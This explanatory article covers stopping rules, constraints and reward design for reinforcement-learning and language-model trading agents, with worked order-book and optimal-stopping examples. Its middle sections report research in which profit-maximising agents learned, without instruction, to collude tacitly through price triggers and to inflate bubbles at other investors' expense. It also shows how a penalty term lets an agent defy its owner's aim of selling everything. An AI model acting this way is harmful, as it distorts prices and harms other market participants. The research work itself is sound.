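# Stopping rules and constraints for trading agents that learn to maximise profit

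## What are learning agents in markets, and in what senses can they stop?

A trading agent is a program that decides what to buy and sell in a financial market and sends the orders itself. Older agents follow fixed rules written by a person. A learning agent changes its behaviour based on the results of its trades, using reinforcement learning or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error against a numerical score, called the reward, which is usually profit after costs.

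Programs replaced people in parts of the market long ago. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech from his time on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) recalled that as a young trader he would prepare several possible orders before the US jobs figures came out, then race to send the right one. He said no sensible person now expects to make steady money that way. He asked whether neural networks (programs that turn inputs into outputs through layers of adjustable weights) could go further and become "deep trading agents", which select and execute whole strategies. He thought this was possible in theory but saw nothing of the sort in the market at the time.

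### How a sale moves a price

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of offers to trade. Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, set out the standard mechanics. A limit order names a price and waits in the book until someone accepts it, which may never happen. A market order trades at once against the best orders waiting. The highest price that any buyer offers is the best bid, the lowest price that any seller asks is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Here is a small book for an invented share:

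| Buyers offer | Shares wanted | Sellers ask | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10.00 | 300 | £10.02 | 250 |
| £9.99 | 200 | £10.03 | 400 |
| £9.97 | 300 | £10.05 | 500 |
| £9.94 | 400 | £10.08 | 600 |
| £9.85 | 1,000 | £10.12 | 900 |

Suppose someone sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares. The first 300 sell at £10.00, the next 200 at £9.99, the next 300 at £9.97 and the last 200 at £9.94. The seller receives £9,977, which is £23 less than 1,000 shares would fetch at the original best bid. The sale has lowered the best bid to £9.94 and widened the spread from 2p to 8p, and this change is called its price impact.

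The size of the impact depends on liquidity, meaning how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much. If buyers wanted half as many shares at every price in the table, the last shares in the same sale would sell at £9.85, and the cost would more than triple to £77.50.

The arithmetic covers only direct impact, in which the sale uses up orders already in the book. Other traders may also see the sale and cancel their bids or start selling too. Cheridito and Weiss call this indirect impact. It causes problems when training an agent on historical data, because the recorded traders cannot react to the agent's orders.

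Borrowing magnifies all of this for the account that holds the shares. Suppose a fund with £10,000 of its own borrows £40,000 and buys 5,000 shares at £10.00. Its leverage, the size of the position divided by its own money, is five. If the price falls 6%, to £9.40, the shares are worth £47,000, and the fund has £7,000 left after the debt. Its drawdown, the fall from the account's highest value so far, is 30%. The lender also sets a margin requirement, a minimum amount of the owner's money behind the position. If the minimum is 15% of the position's value, the fund needs £7,050 and is £50 short, so the lender demands more cash or sells the shares through the same order book that other traders use.

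### An agent that learns to sell

Suppose an agent has an hour to sell 1,000 shares and can act every five minutes. In reinforcement learning, the designer has to specify four things, and Cheridito and Weiss's version of this problem illustrates them.

The state is the information available to the agent at each step. It includes the prices and volumes in the order book and the recent flow of orders and cancellations. It also includes facts that other traders cannot see: the time left, the shares left and the place of the agent's orders in each queue.

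The action is a way of dividing the remaining shares. With the book above, one action would be to sell 300 immediately by market order, post 200 as a limit order at £10.02 and hold back 500.

The reward compares the cash from each step with what the same shares would have brought at the opening best bid:

$r_n = (c_n - q_n p_0) / M$

Here $c_n$ is the cash received in step $n$, $q_n$ the number of shares sold, $p_0$ the opening best bid and $M$ the total to sell. Selling all 1,000 shares in the first second scores (9,977 − 10,000)/1,000, or minus 2.3p per share. Selling 300 at £10.00 scores zero, and if a buyer later takes the 200 at £10.02, the agent gains 0.4p per share, averaged over the whole order. The other 500 remain exposed to later price changes.

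The policy is the learned rule that links states to actions, in this case a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. During training the agent works through the selling period repeatedly in a simulated market, with the aim of maximising the expected sum of rewards over the hour. When an action leads to a higher total than the average from that state, the training procedure adjusts the network to make that action more likely. The agent is not programmed to sell slowly, but it tends to learn to do so if selling slowly earns more. The trained algorithm beat standard strategies, such as selling equal blocks at equal intervals, in simulated order books that contained random traders, traders who responded to imbalances in the book and one large strategic trader.

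This reward includes price impact only where it lowers the agent's own receipts, so it leaves out the 8p spread that the next trader faces.

The owner of an agent built on a language model instead states the task in words. The model receives prices, news and account data as text and produces orders, usually by calling other software that sends them. In *Agents of change*, a 2026 speech, the Bank of England's deputy governor Breeden said that agentic systems are new because they carry out sequences of actions on their own, whereas earlier generative systems produced content on request.

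The first difficulty in restraining such an agent is that its objective is harder to inspect. The selling agent's objective can be written on one line, but no comparable formula exists for a language model, whose behaviour comes from its training text, later tuning and the owner's instructions. Hall made a related point about training from human feedback, in which people repeatedly choose the better of two outputs and the model shifts towards their choices. This technique helps when nobody can write down the right reward, but the resulting reward function is unknown.

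The selling agent learns when training changes the weights of its network. A language model can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same, because notes on earlier trades are added to its input. Hall treated both further training and new text in the prompt as ways of adapting to a changed market, and warned that both can overreact to new information. Further training can even completely overwrite what an agent learned earlier, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A firm can also combine the two designs by training a language model further on trading profit.

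### Five events that people call stopping

When people say that an agent has stopped, they may mean that it has closed a position. It has sold what it held, or bought back what it owed, and it may open a new position a second later. For example, the leveraged fund above might have a simple stop-loss that sells its 5,000 shares if the price touches £9.70. Closing the position ends the risk from that holding, but it requires a trade, often a large one. A book as deep as the one in the table has bids for only 2,200 shares, fewer than half of what the fund would need to sell.

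They may mean a pause, in which the agent sends no new orders for a while and then resumes. The agent can still lose money during a pause, since 5,000 shares held on borrowed money lose £50 for every penny the price falls. A pause can also hurt other people. If the agent had been supplying half of the bids in the table and withdrew them when it paused, that alone would produce the thin book in which a 1,000-share sale costs £77.50.

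Withdrawing a strategy for good takes longer. A person or a rule first has to conclude that the strategy no longer works, and a run of losses may just be bad luck. A large portfolio can then take days to sell off, so the agent may keep trading well after the decision to retire it.

An agent can also stop learning but keep trading. Its owner fixes the policy and the agent trades as before, so other traders would see no interruption. An agent that no longer trades can still train on recorded data. If the agent uses a language model, fixing the weights does not fully fix its behaviour, because stored notes and changing prompts continue to alter what it does.

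Finally, a firm's kill switch or an exchange's circuit breaker can halt the agent from outside, regardless of the agent's policy. Hall wanted every trading algorithm to have both internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch, because he thought no one could fully rule out that a neural network would behave unpredictably or fail to adapt.

Any one of these events can easily happen without the others. For example, a firm can use its kill switch and still own all its shares. A rule that "the agent will stop if it loses too much" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what happens to the agent's orders, holdings and training.

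### Rules, constraints and penalties

A stopping rule consists of a condition and an instruction for what to do when it is met. For example, the selling agent could be required to cancel every waiting order after sixty minutes and sell whatever is left at the market price. Cheridito and Weiss use a rule of this kind and note that traders fairly commonly set such a time limit. Without the instruction, the agent could reach the limit with 200 unsold shares and no rule for what to do with them.

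A hard constraint applies to every action while trading continues. In the same set-up, an action is a set of fractions of the remaining shares that must add up to one, so no available action sells more shares than the agent has. The requirement to hold zero shares at the deadline is also a hard constraint. The forced sale enforces it, so one mechanism can serve as both a stopping rule and a way to enforce a constraint.

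Cheridito and Weiss mention an alternative to the forced sale, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for any leftover stock. For example, suppose the designer values unsold shares at the opening price of £10.00 and deducts 5p for each, and the agent reaches the last minute with 200 shares. If buyers are offering £9.97 for all of them, selling loses 3p a share, which is less than the penalty, so the agent sells. If the only bids are at £9.85, selling loses 15p a share, so the policy with the highest reward keeps the shares and takes the 5p penalty. The owner, who wanted all the shares sold by the end of the hour, is then left holding stock after the price has fallen. A larger penalty makes this rarer, but it can still happen if the price falls far enough, unless the penalty exceeds any loss the agent could make by selling.

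### Whom a limit protects

All three forms of restraint can serve quite different people. Hall suggested judging the health of a whole system by how it responds to an outside shock. The system is stable if it absorbs the shock and unstable if it amplifies it.

The fund's stop-loss at £9.70 works as intended for the owner, since it gets the fund out before the loss grows. For the market, the shock was a fall in price, and the rule responds to it with an order to sell 5,000 more shares. A limit meant for the market might instead forbid the agent to sell more in one order than buyers want at the best bid, or require it to leave some bids in the book while prices fall. Either limit would help the market absorb the shock but could leave the owner holding a falling asset for longer.

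Some limits protect both an agent's owner and the market. A cap on leverage, for example, guards the owner against ruin and the market against a forced sale. But the risk metrics and "stop-out limits" that Hall thought any deep trading agent would need are meant to manage the agent's own risk and profit, and it would be a mistake to assume they protect anyone else. Hall's former committee is worried about the effects on the market. In November 2026 it examined how agents that respond to similar information could amplify volatility, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

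### How far firms use such agents

The best figures come from the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey of the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It drew 196 responses, but the findings on agents come from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The same share, 80%, used agents to support human decisions, while 46% had agents that execute actions within preset rules and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. The shares overlap because one firm can run several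 types of agent.

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two, but nearly half of the firms had an agent that acts within preset rules, and such an agent may well need no sign-off for each action. The figures count firms, so they don't show how many agents act without approval. Firm counts are also only a rough guide because the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The results describe the participants and not the whole sector, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

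An even smaller share, no more than 9% of the full respondents, expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades or initiating payments, including plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article. Traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though traders have an interest in giving that answer. Breeden said in June that firms use autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Hall had described a similar division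 of labour two years earlier, with deep learning used to look for trading signals and simpler, more predictable algorithms used to act on them.

Other surveys give very different totals, mostly because "agent" and "autonomy" are loosely defined. Seers, reporting for Reuters, cited a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance finding that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI. Burges Salmon's *an eye on ai in financial services* reads the same survey as showing that over half are experimenting and around 21% have moved past the pilot stage. CIO Dive reported a Cloud Security Alliance finding that 62% of financial firms have agents, and that 93% of those firms give them autonomy. That 93% and the UK's 2% probably do not measure the same thing. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates and found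 30% using agentic AI and 25% piloting it, with some uses related to trading.

Very little of this concerns learning agents that trade real money on their own. A reinforcement-learning program that executes large orders might count as an AI agent at one firm and an ordinary algorithm at another. The figures above don't measure how much money such programs control, how often a person overrides them or how much they have lost. Firms with profitable agents have good reason to keep the details private, so much of the public evidence on how these agents behave comes from simulated markets like the one Cheridito and Weiss built.

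## Does maximising profit give an agent any reason to stop or hold back?

It does where the agent's own trading costs it money. Suppose an agent works out that an asset is worth 10 more than its price, and that each unit it buys raises the price of the whole order by 1. If it buys $q$ units, it makes $10 - q$ on each of them, so its profit is

$10q - q^2$

The agent earns its maximum profit of 25 by buying 5 units. A sixth unit would earn 4 but make the other five more expensive by 1 each, leaving the agent 1 worse off. So it stops when the price is halfway to the asset's value. An agent that ignored its own price impact would buy 10 units and earn nothing.

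Now suppose the purchases also harm other people, for example by widening spreads or causing sudden price moves. This is an external cost, meaning harm that falls on others and so doesn't appear in the agent's profit. If the external cost is $q^2$, the figures look like this:

| Units bought | Agent's profit | External cost | Profit minus external cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
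| 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 18.75 | 56.25 | −37.5 |

At 5 units, the harm to others equals the agent's profit. The best volume for everyone together is 2.5 units. Cutting the volume from 5 units to 2.5 reduces the profit by a quarter and the harm by three quarters, because the last units bought add little profit and a lot of harm. For example, going from 4 units to 5 adds 1 to the agent's profit and 9 to the harm.

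An agent that maximises profit has no reason to cut back from 7.5 units to 2.5. Both quantities would earn it the same reward during training, although the external cost is nine times as large at 7.5.

The formula for the external cost is invented, and a different one would give different savings. A small step back from the profit maximum always sacrifices little profit, because the profit curve is flat at the top, but how much harm it removes depends on the case. Trading can even benefit others, since buying an underpriced asset moves its price towards its value, which helps anyone who relies on that price.

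### Val and Flo

Hall's 2024 speech compared two imagined agents, one that profits by correcting prices and one that profits by anticipating other traders.

He called the first one "Val". It uses past prices and economic data to estimate what an asset should cost, then buys below that value and sells above it. In normal times, its search for profit makes prices more accurate. Val would attract more money as it beat human traders, who would gradually leave the market.

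Hall worried that a market full of such agents would be brittle. In one example he gave, an image-recognition network very confidently identified a panda as a gibbon after researchers changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. He asked whether a tiny change in prices could similarly flip a trading network from "buy" to "strong sell". He also expected that as money crowded into one strategy, each trade would earn less, so firms would borrow more. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included Nobel prize winners, nearly collapsed in this way after the Asian and Russian crises of 1997 and 1998, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had to coordinate a rescue.

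"Flo" trades on flows, the orders other people are about to send. If an asset is already cheap but more selling is on the way, Flo sells too and pushes the price further from its value. A sudden rush of selling hurts Val, but Flo can make money from it. Hall argued that Flo might therefore learn to make such episodes larger or more frequent. This incentive could show in its behaviour only when a shock hit.

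Parts of this argument rest on evidence. The image experiment took place but did not involve trading, and people, not learning agents, ran Long-Term Capital Management. High-frequency trading programs already try to predict other traders' orders, sometimes by sending small orders and watching the response. Hall noted that these programs have not historically relied on deep learning, and a Dutch regulator's survey that he cited found that proprietary trading firms mainly used simple regression models, with inputs such as the size and balance of the order book. The rest of the argument was conjecture, since Hall described the idea that networks would make markets more correlated as his intuition and had no example of an agent that had learned to profit from instability.

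Breeden (2024) later took up the argument in *Engaging with the machine*, warning that a model told to make money could learn the value of amplifying a shock or of colluding with another model. At the time, 11% of the UK firms surveyed used AI for algorithmic trading. In June 2026, Breeden said that agents would probably soon devise and execute trading strategies. This makes Hall's premise about adoption more plausible, but it isn't evidence of what the agents would learn.

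The one part of Flo's behaviour for which Hall could point to an experiment was collusion.

### How two agents can learn to trade less

If a second agent with the same information joins the volume example, each agent makes 10 minus the total volume on every unit it buys. If each picks its most profitable volume given what the other does, each buys 3.33 units and earns 11.1. If they acted as a cartel, each would buy 2.5 units and earn 12.5. But the cartel is hard to sustain, because when one agent buys 2.5 units, the other's most profitable choice is to buy 3.75, which raises its own profit to 14.1 and cuts its partner's to 9.4.

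Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning agents would move towards the cartel without any agreement, communication or instruction to collude. Their simulated market runs in rounds, each with a new asset that pays out and expires at the end. Two agents know exactly what the asset will pay. A noise trader buys or sells at random, and a group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sees the total of the agents' and the noise trader's orders and sets the price.

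Each agent uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. A row describes a situation: the last price, the last asset's value and the new asset's value. A column is one of 15 order sizes. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the profit from now on if the agent places that order in that situation. After every round the agent updates one entry:

$Q_{new} = (1 - \alpha)\,Q_{old} + \alpha\,[\pi + \rho \max Q_{next}]$

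Here $\pi$ is the profit just made and $\max Q_{next}$ is the highest entry for the next situation. The weight on future profit, $\rho$, was 0.95. The learning rate, $\alpha$, was 0.01, so each round moved the entry one hundredth of the way towards the new evidence. The agents chose many orders at random at first and fewer as training continued. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, and a run counted as finished only when both agents' strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds.

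In a market with little random trading and many investors who ignored news, the agents captured about 75% of the gap between competitive profit and cartel profit. Each earned around 10% more than it would have by competing. In the volume example, a perfect cartel raises profit by 12.5%, and three quarters of that gain is 9.4%, which is close to the agents' result.

The agents sustained this with what economists call a price trigger. Both trade cautiously until the price moves too far, then both trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profit. Dou and colleagues checked for this in several ways, including adding a surprise order that moved the price against the agents. The agents didn't react when the surprise order was about 0.25% of an agent's usual order. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next round, by a similar amount in each case, and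 slightly more aggressively than usual in the round after that.

The researchers also forced one agent, for one round, to trade more than it had learned to. That agent earned more than usual and the other lost out. In the next round, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. Finally, the researchers removed the last price from the agents' tables. The extra profit fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the agents were using the price to restrain each other.

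The agents learn this behaviour by updating a table of numbers, without knowing that they have a rival. Early in training, when both agents choose at random, aggressive orders earn the most. The agents then settle on aggressive orders, which competes away the profit and gradually lowers the table entries for those orders. Through occasional random choices, they find that cautious orders do better after only a moderate price move. Cautious orders also keep the next price move moderate, so the same situation recurs and the entries for cautious orders in that situation rise. After a large price move, aggressive orders remain the best choice, which works as a punishment even though neither agent has any concept of punishing.

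So profit can teach an agent to hold back even more than competition would make it, but this restraint doesn't protect the market. In the volume example, the value is 10 above the starting price. The two competing agents raise the price by 6.67, while the cartel raises it by only 5. In the simulations, more collusion went with larger gaps between price and value, lower liquidity and lower price informativeness, which the paper measures by how much the informed agents' orders vary compared with the random ones. The invented external cost of $q^2$ would wrongly count the cartel as an improvement because it trades less, so a designer can't treat low volume as proof that an agent is harmless.

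### Caution learned by mistake

When random trading was heavy, an agent could infer little from the last price about what the other agent had done, so price triggers stopped working. The agents still earned more than competing agents would have, but for a quite different reason.

Suppose a large order is worth 10 on average and a small one 9. After some bad luck, the agent's estimate for the large order falls to 8. The agent switches to small orders and rarely tries the large one again, so the estimate stays at 8. If good luck had pushed the estimate to 12 instead, the agent would have kept placing large orders, and further results would have brought the estimate back to 10. Underestimates of large orders therefore last much longer than overestimates.

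Both agents end up too cautious, and each gains from the other's caution. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more for a round, it made extra money without retaliation from the other, then immediately returned to smaller orders. Dou and colleagues call the price triggers "artificial intelligence" and the learned caution "artificial stupidity". The agents' share of the possible cartel gain was high when random trading was either rare or very heavy, and lower in between.

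An owner should not rely on this second kind of restraint. The agent is passing up profit it could make, so an owner who noticed would want to retrain it. But the effect persisted across a broad range of learning settings, so it may be hard to remove by adjusting those alone.

In the simulated quiet market, each agent earned about 54 per round on average, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. Most of that loss would have occurred without collusion, because the agents knew the asset's value and the investors did not. If collusion raised profits by 10%, it accounts for roughly 10 of the 108. In the noisier market, the same investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

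### Is it collusion, and would it happen in a real market?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion". He wrote that to collude is to have a secret agreement, and that the Wharton paper denies there was any agreement or intent.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. They call an outcome collusive if the agents earn more than they would by competing and each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by deviating. They acknowledge that earlier work on pricing algorithms might not count the learned caution as collusion. Brown's objection matters for deciding whether anyone has done wrong, but prices are just as inaccurate whatever the behaviour is called.

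A bigger problem is that training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. Even if an exchange offered a new expiring contract every minute, 20 million rounds would take more than 200 years of ordinary trading days, so no agent could learn this from scratch in a live market with rounds like these.

The researchers reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them. Their own computing cluster, with 400 processor cores, could finish a whole experiment in at most six hours, which makes the number of rounds practical. However, the two agents in the main experiments learned against each other from the start, while rival firms would train their agents separately and bring them together later. An agent that had learned one price trigger might then meet a rival that had learned a different one, or none.

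The market in the experiments is also very simple. Real traders don't know exactly what an asset will pay, and conditions change before they have seen the same situation a million times. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that experiments on algorithms carry over better than experiments on people, because being in a laboratory doesn't affect how an algorithm behaves. That removes one source of error, but it doesn't make the simulated market resemble a real one. Changing the amount of random trading also changed the experiments' results. On the other hand, giving the agents a longer memory of prices and orders strengthened the collusion based on price triggers, so the agents' simplicity may have limited it.

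Rivals could also erode the extra profit. In the simulations, collusion weakened as the number of informed agents grew, whichever mechanism caused it. People may be among those rivals, since they can have information the algorithms lack. Goldstein says early theoretical work suggests people may keep an advantage in many cases.

Competition also has a drawback, though. With ten competing agents in the volume example, each buys only 0.91 units, but together they buy 9.1. The price is then close to the asset's value, which is good for anyone relying on it. But if the harm to others is the square of total volume, it rises from 25 under a cartel to about 83. Each agent bears only a small part of the price impact it causes, so the reason for restraint given at the start of this section has almost disappeared. Whether more competition helps depends on whether the main harm comes from inaccurate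 prices or from heavy trading.

As of July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit their paper. They report that Calvano and colleagues had earlier found price triggers in a simpler setting, among algorithms that set retail prices, so at least one of the two mechanisms also occurs outside the market Dou and colleagues studied. According to the same paper, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. None of this shows that agents in real markets have learned to collude. Goldstein points out that researchers can't easily look for collusion in trading records, because they don't know which traders use which algorithms.

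### Learning to pump up a price

Flo was supposed to learn that instability is profitable, which is worse than trading cautiously. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025), a follow-up by the same three economists, comes much closer to testing this.

The agents in the collusion experiments mostly react to past results. The new agents have a planning module that lets them anticipate how a trade will affect later prices. The simulated market also has investors who buy because the price has been rising, and other traders who bet against mispricing, but only up to a limit.

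Suppose good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 104. The agents buy together at around 102, and the rising price attracts the trend followers, who push it to 110. The agents then sell to them as the price falls back towards 104. These numbers are invented, but Goldstein describes the same pattern in the simulations. Without communicating, the agents amplified a real rise in value, sold together and profited at the expense of the trend followers.

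This kind of cooperation is harder to sustain than cooperating by trading less. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each agent has an incentive to sell before the others, so a plan to hold together tends to fail. If no large bubble has formed, the others have little way to punish an agent that abandons the plan. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* reports that the agents overcame both problems by learning more complex price triggers.

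This is the best support so far for Hall's conjecture about Flo. The agents were rewarded for profit and had no instruction to manipulate anyone, yet they learned to make price swings larger. But the result depends on having enough trend followers to make a bubble profitable, and the researchers had filled the market with them. Real markets also contain trend followers. Whether the strategy would be profitable there depends on how many there are and how quickly other traders would bet against the bubble. Goldstein reports that volatility and fragility increased but doesn't say by how much.

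There is even less evidence for agents built on language models. Lopez (2025) presented a simulated market in which language models trade, with example runs that include bubbles, aggressive short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) and "social manipulation". Individual runs can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens, or whether the models found it profitable or were repeating something from their training text.

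On 16 November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. He said authorities needed to guard against collusion, manipulation and trading strategies that cause great volatility or even systemic risk. Three days earlier the Federal Reserve had reported that 87% of the contacts it surveyed saw AI as a salient risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence of concern about trading agents, because respondents' concerns also included cyberattacks and a possible slowdown in AI earnings. The article on Barr's speech gives no example of an algorithm having manipulated a market in this way, so his warning is best read as a judgement about what could happen.

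Human traders have the same incentive to pump up a price, as Hall acknowledged, but different things hold them back. People generally find it hard to coordinate without talking to each other, and authorities investigating them look for messages or other signs of intent. Two learning agents might leave no such evidence. A person also knows that market abuse, including spoofing (misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel), can end a career. Training an agent only on trading profit doesn't expose it to that risk, because the fine and the lost job fall on the firm and its managers and don't appear in the reward.

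## How is a rule for stopping written?

The condition in a stopping rule can come from working out which stop would earn the most. At each moment the agent compares the value of stopping now with the value it can expect if it carries on and stops at the best later time. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem and write it as

$V(x) = \max\{g(x),\ E[V(x')]\}$

Here $x$ is the current situation, $x'$ is the next one, $g(x)$ is the value of stopping now and $E$ is an average over everything that could happen next. $V(x)$ is what the situation is worth to an agent that stops at the best time. Because $V$ appears on both sides, the usual method starts at the last moment, when the agent has to stop, and works backwards.

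Take the leveraged fund from earlier, which holds 5,000 shares priced at £10.00, and suppose it has to sell within two hours. After one hour the price will be either £10.30 or £9.70, with equal chances. The second hour depends on the first, again with equal chances:

| Price after one hour | Possible prices after two hours | Average | Better choice after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10.30 | £10.40 or £10.00 | £10.20 | Sell |
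| £9.70 | £10.00 or £9.60 | £9.80 | Hold |

After an hour, a share is therefore worth £10.30 in the first case and £9.80 in the second. The average is £10.05, which is more than the £10.00 available now, so the fund should wait. It should then sell if the price has risen and hold if it has fallen.

A stop-loss does the opposite. The fund's stop-loss at £9.70 would sell in the one case where holding is worth more, which would lower the average back to £10.00 but raise the worst possible price from £9.60 to £9.70. Holding is worth more there only because the price tends to bounce back after a fall. If £9.70 led to either £9.80 or £9.40, the best rule would sell there too. So an owner who sets a stop-loss either expects falls to continue or cares more about the worst case than the average. The effect on returns in real markets is covered later, under the cost of restraint.

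### Too many prices for a table

Working backwards by hand requires a table with a row for every situation. With ten possible prices for each of 20 shares, the table would have $10^{20}$ rows. According to *Deep optimal stopping* (Becker, Cheridito and Jentzen, 2018), methods that fill in such a table typically work well for up to three variables. The paper replaces the table with neural networks, one for each date on which the agent could stop.

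Training starts from the final date, when the agent must stop. On the date before, a network takes in the current prices and produces a number $F$ between 0 and 1, the probability of stopping. The training procedure simulates thousands of price histories and adjusts the network to raise the average of

$F \times (\text{value of stopping now}) + (1 - F) \times (\text{value of carrying on})$

The value of continuing is the payoff from applying the already trained rules for later dates to the same price history. Once training ends, the rule is to stop if $F$ is at least one half and continue otherwise. The procedure then moves back one date and repeats.

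Becker and colleagues tested this on an option that pays the amount by which the best of several assets exceeds 100. The holder can cash it in on any one of ten dates over three years. With two assets that both start at 100, the learned rule earned 13.895 on average, and a conventional grid calculation puts the best possible value at 13.902. With 500 assets, too many for a grid calculation, the learned rule earned 116.235 after about eight minutes of computing. They estimated an upper limit for any rule by taking the best moment in each price history with hindsight and subtracting an estimate of the part due to luck. The limit was 116.616, so apart from sampling error the learned rule fell short of the best possible value by at most about 0.3%.

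The method can also handle rules that depend on the past, such as a drawdown limit, if the designer adds the relevant history to the network's inputs. Among later papers on the theory, *Deep neural network expressivity for optimal stopping problems* (2022) studied how well deep networks can represent the solutions, and *DeepMartingale* (2025) applied deep learning to the problem that produces the ceiling.

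For a trading agent, the weak point is the simulator. Cashing in the option doesn't move prices in the simulation, but a large holder's sale moves them in a real market. If simulated prices recover more than real ones do, the network will learn to hold falling shares for too long. The ceiling comes from the same simulation, so it can't reveal this mistake.

Most triggers used in practice are much simpler. They compare one measured quantity with a fixed level, so they are easy to check but ignore most of the information available to the agent.

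### Losses and time

A drawdown trigger measures the drawdown as a share of the account's peak:

$D = (\text{peak} - \text{current value}) / \text{peak}$

*A nonlinear optimisation model for constructing minimal drawdown portfolios* (2019) gives the example of a portfolio that starts at 50, rises to 90 and falls to 60. Its drawdown from the peak is 33%, although the owner is 20% ahead overall. A 30% drawdown limit would stop trading at this point, but a 30% limit on losses since the start would not.

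The loss limit is often arbitrary. Zambelli (2016) criticised this in *Determining Optimal Stop-Loss Thresholds via Bayesian Analysis of Drawdown Distributions* and proposed basing the limit on the distribution of a strategy's maximum drawdowns. A tight limit stops a sound strategy during ordinary bad luck, while a loose one may take effect only after most of the loss has occurred. Mahmoud and Goldberg note that a large drawdown may force a sale at the bottom of the market.

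A time trigger can count the days since the last peak instead. *The Temporal Dimension of Risk* (2015) distinguishes the time an investment takes to regain its old peak from the investor's limit on how long to wait before selling. *Minimizing Benchmark-Relative Drawdown Duration via Occupation Time Penalization* (2026) argues that, for fund managers whose clients compare them with a benchmark such as a share index, the length of a bad spell can matter as much as its depth. But a new peak resets the count even if it is only a penny higher, so a strategy that has almost stopped earning can avoid the trigger for years.

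Volume triggers add up everything the agent has bought and sold and stop it at a fixed total, or at a set share of the market's trading. An agent can reach a fixed total while it is halfway through closing a position. A limit such as 10% of market volume avoids that, but it lets the agent trade more in a panic, when everyone else is trading more too.

### Having enough

An agent with a profit target stops once its total profit reaches a set amount. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of choice satisficing, which means looking for a result that is good enough instead of the best one.

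A profit target can protect other people as well as the owner's gains. In the earlier volume example, orders of 2.5 and 7.5 units earn the same profit, but the larger order does far more harm. An agent that builds up its order gradually and stops at that profit buys only 2.5 units, but one that chooses its whole order at once could buy 7.5. For the second agent, the designer would have to add a requirement to reach the target with as little trading as possible.

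The effect of a profit target also depends on how it enters the reward. Suppose the target is £100, the agent has made £80, and it can take a bet with equal chances of winning £20 and losing £200. If the reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it, the agent does best to take this bad bet, because otherwise its reward will be 0. If the reward is profit capped at £100, the agent does best to refuse, because the bet lowers its average reward from £80 to minus £10. But with a capped reward, an agent that has made £150 can lose £50 without any effect on its reward, so it has no reason to trade carefully or to stop. The designer therefore also needs to add an explicit stopping rule.

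Traders often combine a profit target with a loss limit and a time limit, and act on whichever comes first. López de Prado (2017), in *The 7 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, recommended labelling training data in the same way, which he called the triple-barrier method. Suppose a share starts at £10.00, dips to £9.70 and then rises to £10.50. Labelling by the final price would count this as a good purchase. With barriers at £9.80 and £10.20, the label is a loss, because the owner would have sold during the dip. His profit and loss barriers move further apart when prices become more volatile, which avoids stops caused by ordinary noise but allows bigger losses in turbulent markets.

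### Evidence that the strategy no longer works

A strategy can fail without losing much money. One way to catch this is to keep a running total of how far profit falls short of what the owner expected:

$S = \max(0,\ \text{previous } S + \text{expected profit} - \text{actual profit} - \text{allowance})$

The allowance forgives small shortfalls, and the zero stops a good spell from building up credit that would hide a later failure. The agent stops when $S$ reaches an alarm level. Suppose the expected profit is 10 a day, the allowance is 5 and the alarm level is 40:

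| Day | Actual profit | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 + 10 − 10 − 5 = −5, so 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 + 10 − 0 − 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −10 | 5 + 10 + 10 − 5 | 20 |
| 4 | −20 | 20 + 10 + 20 − 5 | 45 |

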